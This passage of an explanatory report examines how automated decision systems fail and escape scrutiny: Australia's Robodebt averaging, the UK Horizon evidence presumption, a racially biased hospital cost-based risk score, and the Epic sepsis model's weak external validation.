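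Social Services first gave the Ombudsman only the new opinion. But Human Services had already given his office the 2015 brief to Morrison, and his staff asked Social Services about the legislation it mentioned. Social Services then handed over the 2014 advice, but claimed that Human Services had since changed the scheme to let recipients correct the figures. This was false, because the original plan had also allowed corrections. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her or Withnell to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

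The deception only partly explains the outcome. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that the draft of the Ombudsman's report included questions about legality that were missing from the final version. Richard Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, told the royal commission that he had still had doubts about the department's advice and should have referred the matter to a tribunal.

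In his April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised many technical problems but concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. That conclusion depends heavily on the qualification "based on the available information". The tax office knew only that the woman in the example had earned $26,000 in a year, and dividing that by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight is accurate on that information. The Ombudsman wrote that he had examined the department's rules for the calculation and was satisfied that they captured the law, but he left out his reasons for doubting this.

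Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that the royal commission judged that the investigation "did more harm than good". I think that is right, because without it critics could at least have said that nobody independent had examined the scheme.

The Ombudsman's office nearly raised the question again in 2019, when a draft follow-up report included a section on legality. The new head of Human Services urged the Ombudsman to remove the section, arguing that it could affect a pending court case and telling him that the legal position was "not uncertain". He removed it on 13 March. On 27 March government solicitors sent her advice to the contrary, and she did not correct what she had told him.

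### Losing quietly at the tribunal

Recipients could also challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, if they understood it well enough. Tribunal members set aside some debts in 2016 and 2017. On 8 March 2017, one member ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of what a person had earned.

Human Services applied each ruling only to the debt in question, which it recalculated from other evidence, and went on averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal. Yet Terry Carney, who served on the tribunal for almost 40 years and repeatedly ruled against the debts, told the royal commission that the department usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports his evidence.

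The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions in these cases, so few people knew about them. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, which would have been a drawback for the department.

A department can have a financial incentive to accept individual tribunal losses rather than risk a public ruling, as some invented figures show. Suppose it has raised 100,000 faulty debts of $2,000 each, and one recipient in 200 goes to the tribunal and wins. Cancelling those 500 debts costs the department $1 million. If none of the successful challengers takes the matter further, it keeps 99.5 per cent of the money despite losing every case. A public ruling that the method is unlawful would put the whole $200 million at risk.

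In 2021 a Federal Court judge wrote that the government could have spared many people hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing so that a court could settle the question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, a guide for agencies, quotes the passage. An agency may appeal if it disagrees with a tribunal and should change its practice if it agrees, but Human Services did neither for more than two years.

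### Advice that stayed in draft

Officials also avoided finding out what independent lawyers and consultants thought. In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The department had never obtained advice on using it in the scheme. The royal commission found that the permanent head, Kathryn Campbell, had officials drop the request because she worried that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

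Human Services then hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help with the scheme's practical problems. By June 2017 the consultants had nearly finished a critical report. They never delivered it, and the royal commission concluded that this was Campbell's decision. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated her actions and found that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

The clearest case came a year later at Social Services, where several staff had become worried about averaging, partly because Carney had published an article criticising it. One of them arranged for the law firm Clayton Utz to advise. In August 2018 the firm sent a draft concluding that the department could not use averaged tax data to decide what a person was entitled to. Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised. The official who had authorised the request left the department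 without passing the draft on to the minister or the department's head. The software was still producing debts more than a year later.

An organisation can ask a question and still remain deliberately ignorant. Social Services asked for an opinion, received a draft and never had it finalised, so nobody had to act on it. A final opinion would have reached senior people, who would have had to stop the scheme or explain why they had not.

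### Why Amato forced the question

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Human Services had to respond to the lawsuit, and it recalculated the debt within days. The following month, government solicitors advised that averaging could not establish a debt for someone whose income had varied. Human Services chose to use other evidence to reduce her debt to nil, hoping the case would end without a ruling on averaging. It also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, but took five months to prepare the request.

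Deanna Amato brought a second case in June, and the government again tried to avoid a ruling. This time the Solicitor-General gave his advice before the case ended. He advised on 24 September that averaged tax data could not show a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. In October another lawyer advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim.

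The government settled Amato's case in November. With the government's consent, the court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy an official that a debt existed. That reasoning applied to everyone whose debt rested on averaging alone, whereas reducing Masterton's debt to nil had changed only one person's account. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

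The legal argument was much the same as the one Social Services' lawyers had made in 2014. This time, however, lawyers had to answer it in a case the government could not simply ignore, and unlike the departments, they were not counting on the savings.

### What it cost

In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. According to the overview on barnoldlaw, it refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.751 billion. The average refund was therefore a little under $2,000.

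The government also settled a class action in November 2020, on the day set for trial. Compensation came to $112 million, but Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* notes that 54 per cent of recipients got less than $300 and a quarter got less than $50. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million to settle a second claim.

Former minister Bill Shorten said in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* that running the scheme and winding it back cost an estimated $971 million, and that the royal commission put the net cost at about $565 million. The scheme was supposed to provide most of a $1.7 billion saving, but it had lost money even before the second settlement.

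### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, the Post Office also held people responsible for a fault in its software. Its Horizon system kept the accounts of local branches run by subpostmasters. When a branch held less cash than Horizon calculated, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster, who usually had no way to check whether the software was wrong.

Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Horizon software. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) compares this with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon came into use in 1996. The yearly average rose from about eight to more than 50. Either subpostmasters had become much less honest or the software was faulty, but English criminal law required courts to presume that the software was working.

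Until it was repealed, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Society Gazette reports that there were fears that prosecutions would fail on technical grounds, and that the Post Office got the change it wanted when the Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Subpostmasters could offer such evidence, but the Post Office and its supplier held most of the records they would have needed. Robodebt recipients had a similar problem with old payslips.

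Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024, but the presumption is still in place. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). According to Gazette.ie's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*, one of the ministry's concerns was that requiring proof that every device works could slow trials. That concern is reasonable for a breathalyser, but much less so for an accounting system whose records are the main evidence of a theft.

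GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a proposed amendment in the House of Lords prompted a minister to say that work on the issue was under way. In March 2026 the Lords discussed dealing with it through the rules of criminal procedure. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records the objection that this would leave the presumption about computer evidence in place.

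### What has changed in Australia

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules behind their automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended a public body with the power to audit such systems. To address the ways officials had avoided examining the calculation, it recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier rulings. The government accepted all of the recommendations, at least in principle (Australian Government, *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

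Progress on publication has been slow. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's office looked at the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to use automated decision-making. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* gives the results:

| What the agency disclosed | Agencies |
|---|---|
| That it used automated decision-making | 4 |
| Something about automated decision-making, but not whether it used it | 9 |
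| Nothing about automated decision-making | 10 |

None of the 23 had published a policy on how it used these systems. One regulator stated that it did not use artificial intelligence without human oversight, while other public documents showed that it used software to calculate fees. Both could be true, since a simple calculator makes automated decisions without being artificial intelligence. Robodebt's averaging was little more than division, so a disclosure rule covering only artificial intelligence might have missed it.

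The review was unusual because the office did not wait for a complaint. But it examined only what agencies published, and an agency that is allowed to automate decisions may not be doing so. The results are therefore limited evidence of how many systems are in use and no evidence of whether their decisions are correct. According to Mondaq, from 10 December 2026 organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies when software makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect people. This will make systems easier to find, but it will not require anyone to test them.

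A new dispute over aged care funding shows why testing matters. In November 2025 the government introduced the Integrated Assessment Tool, which uses fixed rules to place older people in funding levels for care at home. Assessors enter the answers but cannot override the level the algorithm assigns, even when they think it is wrong. In February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked the aged care minister whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*).

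The comparison between the aged care algorithm and Robodebt is fair in some respects. Aged Care Guide reports evidence from a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the tool combines 11 separately validated measures, each with its own errors, and that no studies show how well the combined result predicts the services people need. The result could be wrong even though each measure was validated, just as Robodebt's fortnightly figures could be wrong even when the yearly income was correct. But nobody has shown that this tool breaks the law, as Robodebt's income averaging did, and fixed rules have an advantage over assessors, who might treat similar people differently.

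Requests for review give some reason for concern. Aged Care Guide lists outcomes for 541 of them. Applicants withdrew 215, and another 102 had no legal standing. Officials reconsidered the other 224 decisions, upholding 92 and changing or setting aside 132 (59 per cent of those reconsidered). We can't apply that rate to everyone the tool has assessed, because people who think their result is wrong are more likely to ask for a review.

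A bill in the Senate would give assessors back the power to override the tool. This would help people whose assessors notice a mistake, but on its own it could have the same weakness as the tribunal rulings on Robodebt, which corrected individual results and left the rules unchanged. The change would be more useful if the department also recorded every override and looked for patterns.

In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation related to the government's automated aged care assessment tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) describes it as an investigation of how the government uses the tool. But HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that the office was examining complaints about the system, not the algorithm itself. If so, the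 investigation could improve how complaints are handled without establishing whether the algorithm puts people in the right funding level. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which can examine a programme without waiting for complaints, lists the assessment system as a potential audit in *Aged care single assessment system*.

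## A hospital risk score that predicted cost accurately and need poorly

People caught up in Robodebt at least received a letter they could dispute. Many American hospitals use software to choose patients for extra care, and patients who aren't chosen have no decision to dispute because they never applied. One widely used product passed over Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) revealed this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* by comparing the product's scores with patients' medical records.

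### What the score was for

The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses more attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to enrol the patients who will benefit most. Because nobody can observe that benefit in advance, hospitals assume that the patients who need the most care will benefit most, and developers commonly predict need by predicting cost.

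Tools of this type cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. SCAN Health Plan, in slides about the study, puts the figure for this product at about 70 million.

The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to forecast the patient's total medical spending the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, it automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred anyone above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

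### Equal scores and unequal health

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For each patient, the researchers had the risk score, the claims data used to calculate it, the following year's costs, and health records that included diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. They compared Black and White patients who had the same score.

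| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Following year's cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Following year's cost, in the top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but at the automatic cut-off Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Laboratory results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

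Both results can be true because the hospital system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

Suppose each chronic illness adds $3,000 to a patient's yearly cost (an invented figure), and Black patients cost $1,800 less than White patients with the same number of illnesses. White patients who cost $12,000 then have four illnesses, while Black patients who cost $12,000 have 4.6 on average, because 4.6 × 3,000 − 1,800 = 12,000. A perfect forecast of cost would give both groups the same score. In general, if each illness adds k dollars and the spending gap is g dollars, the gap in illness at equal scores is g/k, and a more accurate forecast of cost would not reduce it.

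The researchers could not say exactly why spending differed, but earlier work suggests several reasons. Insured patients may still struggle to reach a clinic or get time off work, and these problems are more common among poorer people. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients have good historical reasons to distrust hospitals. The spending pattern fits these explanations, since Black patients had fewer specialist visits and operations but more emergency care and dialysis.

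### What a different target would change

To estimate the effect of the health gap on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The 46.5 per cent figure is the study's best-known result, but a hospital could not have put the simulation into practice, because it used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when selecting patients. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method but a different target for each, and tested them on patients whose records they had held back from training. These models are a better guide to what a hospital could do. The table describes the 3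 per cent of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

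Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the highest-scoring group. That group accounted for a smaller share of the hospital's total spending than before, but almost as large a share of its avoidable spending.

The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the existing inputs and training process but changed the target to an index combining predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

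### Why ordinary checks would have passed it

A hospital that tested the product before buying it would probably have checked whether its cost forecasts were accurate, and they were. A more careful hospital might have repeated the test for each racial group, and the score would have passed again. A check of the inputs would not have found race among them.

A comparison of selection rates alone, the kind of test that New York City requires for hiring software, might have led an auditor to conclude wrongly that the hospital software favoured Black patients. Black patients accounted for 11.9 per cent of the records and 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic cut-off, so the software selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. But they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2 for White patients, and selection rates do not account for that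 difference.

The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Comparing the product with its competitors would therefore not have shown that it predicted need poorly.

Doctors made the final decision about many patients and might have noticed that some of their sickest patients had low scores, but they did very little to correct for this. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and their test showed that the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each level of score would have produced 26.9 per cent.

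Patients were even less able to report the fault, because they would have had to know that the score existed and that healthier people had scored higher. In the inspection model, q, the chance that a fault is discovered without an inspection, was close to zero.

Secrecy usually keeps outside researchers from seeing how commercial software works, but this team had the model's scores and input data and knew what it was predicting. The team also had measures of health that did not depend on spending. Its incentives differed from a hospital's as well, because the researchers could publish any fault they found and would not have to pay to fix it.

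### Construct validity

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. They call these things constructs, and construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures its intended construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that people who build automated systems should adopt this idea, and they use the hospital score as one of their examples. For that score, the construct is the need for care and the measure is cost.

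They treat construct validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. The hospital score did well on face validity, which is only about whether the results look plausible, because sick people generally cost more. It did badly on content validity, which is about whether a measure includes everything relevant to the construct and nothing else, because cost reflects a patient's access to care as well as her health.

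The score also had a problem with predictive validity, which requires a measure to predict outcomes that are related to what it is meant to measure but were not used to build it. This is a harder test than comparing predicted costs with the next year's actual costs, because it requires separate evidence. If patients with the same score had really needed the same amount of care, their health should have been roughly equal, and it was not.

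Jacobs and Wallach also warn against relying on agreement between measures that nobody has properly validated. Two risk scores that both predict cost will tend to agree about which patients need help, and a hospital could mistake that agreement for evidence that the scores measure need.

Their argument is weaker where they treat the low share of Black patients, 18 per cent, as a sign of trouble in itself. They reason that the share should be higher because Black Americans have worse health on average. That is a good reason to investigate, but only the comparison of equally scored patients established that the score was at fault.

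### Three ways to pass a test and be wrong

The hospital score had the wrong target, because it predicted cost instead of need. The housing office's software in the earlier example also had the wrong target, because it learned to reproduce the decisions of caseworkers who had misread the rules. In both cases, the test used the same flawed target as the system, so a good result was not evidence that the decisions were right.

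A system can also have the right target but pass its test on unrepresentative data. Suppose a hospital tests a pneumonia detector on X-rays from its intensive care unit, where the disease is usually advanced, and then uses it in a walk-in clinic, where early cases are harder to see. A test result that is accurate for intensive care may be badly wrong for the clinic. Real pneumonia detectors have performed quite differently across hospital systems, according to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*. External validation (testing a model on data from a different place or period) can reveal this problem. Many hospitals began using a widely sold sepsis detection model before independent researchers had externally validated it.

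A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Researchers call this shortcut learning when the model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found a clear example in models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They trained their own models in the same way as several published ones with high reported accuracy.

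The training data made a shortcut easy to find. The images without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, while the 408 images with it came from scientific publications and assorted websites. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore separated the sick from the healthy, even if it had nothing to do with disease. For example, the sources differed in how patients were positioned and in the style of the letter marking the left or right side of the body.

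The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. To check the cause, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. This moved the models' predictions towards the group each marker came from, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, the models could identify a patient's sex in both sets of X-rays. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could gain accuracy by predicting COVID-19 from sex alone. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

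| Fault | Would more test cases from the same source reveal it? | Would a test at another hospital reveal it? | What is more likely to reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | No | No, if the test uses the same target | A separate measure of what the system is for |
| Unrepresentative test data | No | Yes, if that hospital differs in the relevant way | Test data from the place where people will use the system |
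| Shortcut | No | Only if the shortcut fails there | Changing one feature at a time to see what alters the answer |

### The case for predicting cost

UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the product as Impact Pro, responded to the study by saying that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). This is a complete defence if a hospital wants to know how much money to set aside for next year, because a model that predicted illness instead would give it a worse budget.

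The argument that every available target is a proxy also has some merit, because health has no single measure. The number of chronic illnesses on record is imperfect too, since patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. If Black patients are less likely to receive a diagnosis, counting diagnoses understates how much sicker they are. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call cost a reasonable choice, because the programmes aim partly to save money and patients with high future costs might gain the most from them.

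But hospitals were using the score to choose patients for care programmes, and the defence is much weaker for that purpose. The programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on some other services, such as primary care. A hospital interested only in savings would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs. In the researchers' experiment, the patients ranked highest by a model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5 per cent of those costs, compared with 18.7 per cent for the model trained on total cost. The group also included about 50 per cent more Black patients.

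Responsibility is harder to assign. In Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. She noted that the study covered one medical centre and that good practice is to consider more than cost. The same gap appeared in the developer's own data on 3.7 million patients, which largely answers the objection about a single centre as far as the score is concerned, but those data did not cover how other hospitals used it. The company also argued that the score was only one of many things to consider, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. At the hospital in the study, though, the doctors' knowledge had made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled.

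### What regulators and developers did next

The study did not name the product. For its article *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Scientific American asked eight large health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries to comment on the results, and all declined.

New York's financial and health regulators acted only after researchers had examined the algorithm. They wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared in *Science*, and told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare reported that the regulators called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

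The developer had already agreed to work with the researchers on a better target, aiming to include it in a later version. The 84 per cent reduction came from an experiment during that work, so it is evidence that a repair was possible, but not that hospitals received one. The study also prompted at least one other company, Milliman, to test its own risk models, called MARA, for racial bias, using measures similar to those in the study. The MARA models do not use a patient's past costs as an input, but that alone would not prevent the problem, because a model can predict cost from diagnoses.

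New York's financial regulator later told insurers to test their use of artificial intelligence and outside data for unfair discrimination. According to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, the guidance covers underwriting and pricing, which are different from choosing patients for extra care.

The main federal rule, from May 2024, implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its text in the Federal Register (2024) includes a section on "patient care decision support tools". According to The Salus Group's summary, *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, organisations that use such tools must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination.

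In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The official notice of the ruling, published in June 2026, does not list the section on decision tools among the affected provisions, and according to the notice the rest of the rule remains in force (Federal Register, 2026). HHS, the federal health department, also said it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against racial discrimination.

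The department invites people who believe they have suffered discrimination to file a complaint. A patient whom Impact Pro passed over would have had little to put in one, so the duty on hospitals to look for discrimination themselves is more useful in a case like this. Its effect will depend on what they compare, because a hospital that checks whether race is an input, or compares forecast costs with actual costs, could examine the same score today and find nothing wrong.

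## The Epic sepsis model: wide use before independent testing

The Epic sepsis model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, fell well short of its developer's figures, whereas the cost-based risk score predicted cost as well as its developer claimed. A hospital could have discovered the shortfall by comparing the model's scores with what happened to its own patients. But hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model by June 2021, when a team at the University of Michigan published such a comparison.

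### How the model reached hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to severe infection that damages the body's organs. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021) attributes nearly a million American hospital stays a year to sepsis and reports that 12.5 to 15 per cent of patients with it die in hospital. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want to recognise sepsis as soon as they can.

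Many hospitals keep their patient records in software from Epic Systems, which added the sepsis model to that software in 2018. The model takes facts from a patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medicines, gives each a weight learned from past patients, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when it reaches a set threshold.

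International guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis. A hospital that already used Epic's records system could do this without finding another supplier or connecting a new product to its data. Epic also had encouraging results from three sites. It reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

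The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Suppose the model gives scores of 9 and 4 to two patients with sepsis, and 7, 3 and 2 to three patients without it. There are six ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. The patient with 9 scores higher than all three patients without sepsis, and the patient with 4 scores higher than two of them. The model therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

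### The Michigan test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, closer to the 0.5 expected from chance than to the top of the range Epic reported.

The researchers also counted what would happen if a score of 6 or more set off an alert.

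| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases, even though it flagged 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. An alert is most useful when doctors have not yet acted, but the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7 per cent of all those with sepsis.

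Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic and the researchers disagreed mainly about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone were an imprecise definition and not one that mattered to patients.

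Billing codes can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay, but they are a poor guide to the hour it began, which an early warning depends on. They were therefore partly the wrong target, like cost in the earlier case. The model also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the patient's score may rise at 12.15. A test based on billing codes could count that as a success, although the doctor already suspected sepsis.

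Fahad Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), which also used Michigan patients. When they included scores from the whole hospital stay, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only scores from before the first order for a blood culture, a sign that a doctor already suspected infection. So the model often gave patients with sepsis high scores only after their doctors had begun to act.

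Other hospitals also got poor results. The meta-analysis that reports Epic's range combined three independent studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model in two county emergency departments in Houston, where it also performed poorly. But *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across published tests, so the model was worse than chance in one setting and as good as Epic claimed in another.

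### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaced the weighted sum with a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can adjust the model using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

The first independent test of the new version at several health systems appeared in February 2026, about four years after its release. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions side by side on 227,091 hospital visits at four systems. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. The new version did better at every site and on every measure. Epic's own figures of 0.83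 to 0.86 were about right.

To compare sites fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold at the score that would catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the test.

| New version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
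| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Even at MetroHealth, which had the highest AUC, four out of five flagged patients did not have sepsis, because sepsis is rare and the AUC does not reflect that. Among 1,000 MetroHealth patients, about 18 had sepsis, and the model flagged 11 of them. It also flagged 39 (4 per cent) of the other 982.

The thresholds show why a hospital needs to test the model itself. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught far fewer than 60 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases.

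Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. With those patients included, the model caught about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases rather than 60 (last row of the table). The lower figure is a little unfair to the model, since no software can give much warning about someone who arrives with sepsis.

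All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients before using it, so the study cannot show how well the model works for a hospital that skips this step. The study also did not examine whether the alerts reduced deaths.

### Why no hospital had much reason to go first

Testing the model requires people who can extract old scores, decide which patients really had sepsis and work out when it began. One hospital pays for that work, but every hospital that uses the model can read the result. Suppose a test costs $150,000 and would save each of 300 hospitals $20,000 in wasted staff time. Together they would gain $6 million, but a hospital that paid for the test alone would lose $130,000. (These figures are invented.)

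The wide variation between hospitals weakens this explanation. One hospital's result is only a rough guide to another's, so each hospital would benefit from its own test. But a hospital has to run that test to learn how much its own results differ, and until then the developer's figures are free and look authoritative.

Epic also knew much more about the model than its customers did, because it had built the model, chosen the definition of sepsis and run the first tests. Outsiders could still struggle to get basic information years later. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a February 2025 video meeting with Epic as their source for the new version's accuracy in Epic's own tests. Secrecy did not entirely prevent independent testing, though, because a hospital can compare the model's scores with its patients' records without knowing how the model works.

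A hospital that did not run this comparison was unlikely to notice the missed cases. When a patient with sepsis gets worse without an alert, staff see a common and often fatal disease taking its usual course. Good doctors make the fault harder to see, because they recognise many of these patients themselves and treat them in time. Staff notice false alarms but can dismiss them as a nuisance. In the inspection model, the fault had a low chance of being discovered without a deliberate check, and the organisation that could have looked for it would have paid the whole cost of doing so.

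### How many hospitals test

Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 national survey to measure how common local testing was. Their article in *Health Affairs* covers predictive models of all kinds, including those for billing and scheduling. MedTech Dive reports that 1,696 hospitals, 65 per cent of those surveyed, used such models. Of these, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. Roughly 660 hospitals therefore used predictive models without reporting a local accuracy test.

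Hospitals were more likely to test their predictive AI models if they had built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* notes that hospitals relying on models from their records supplier tested less often. Hospitals got the Epic sepsis model from their records supplier. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons the researchers suggested for skipping tests, including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody required testing.

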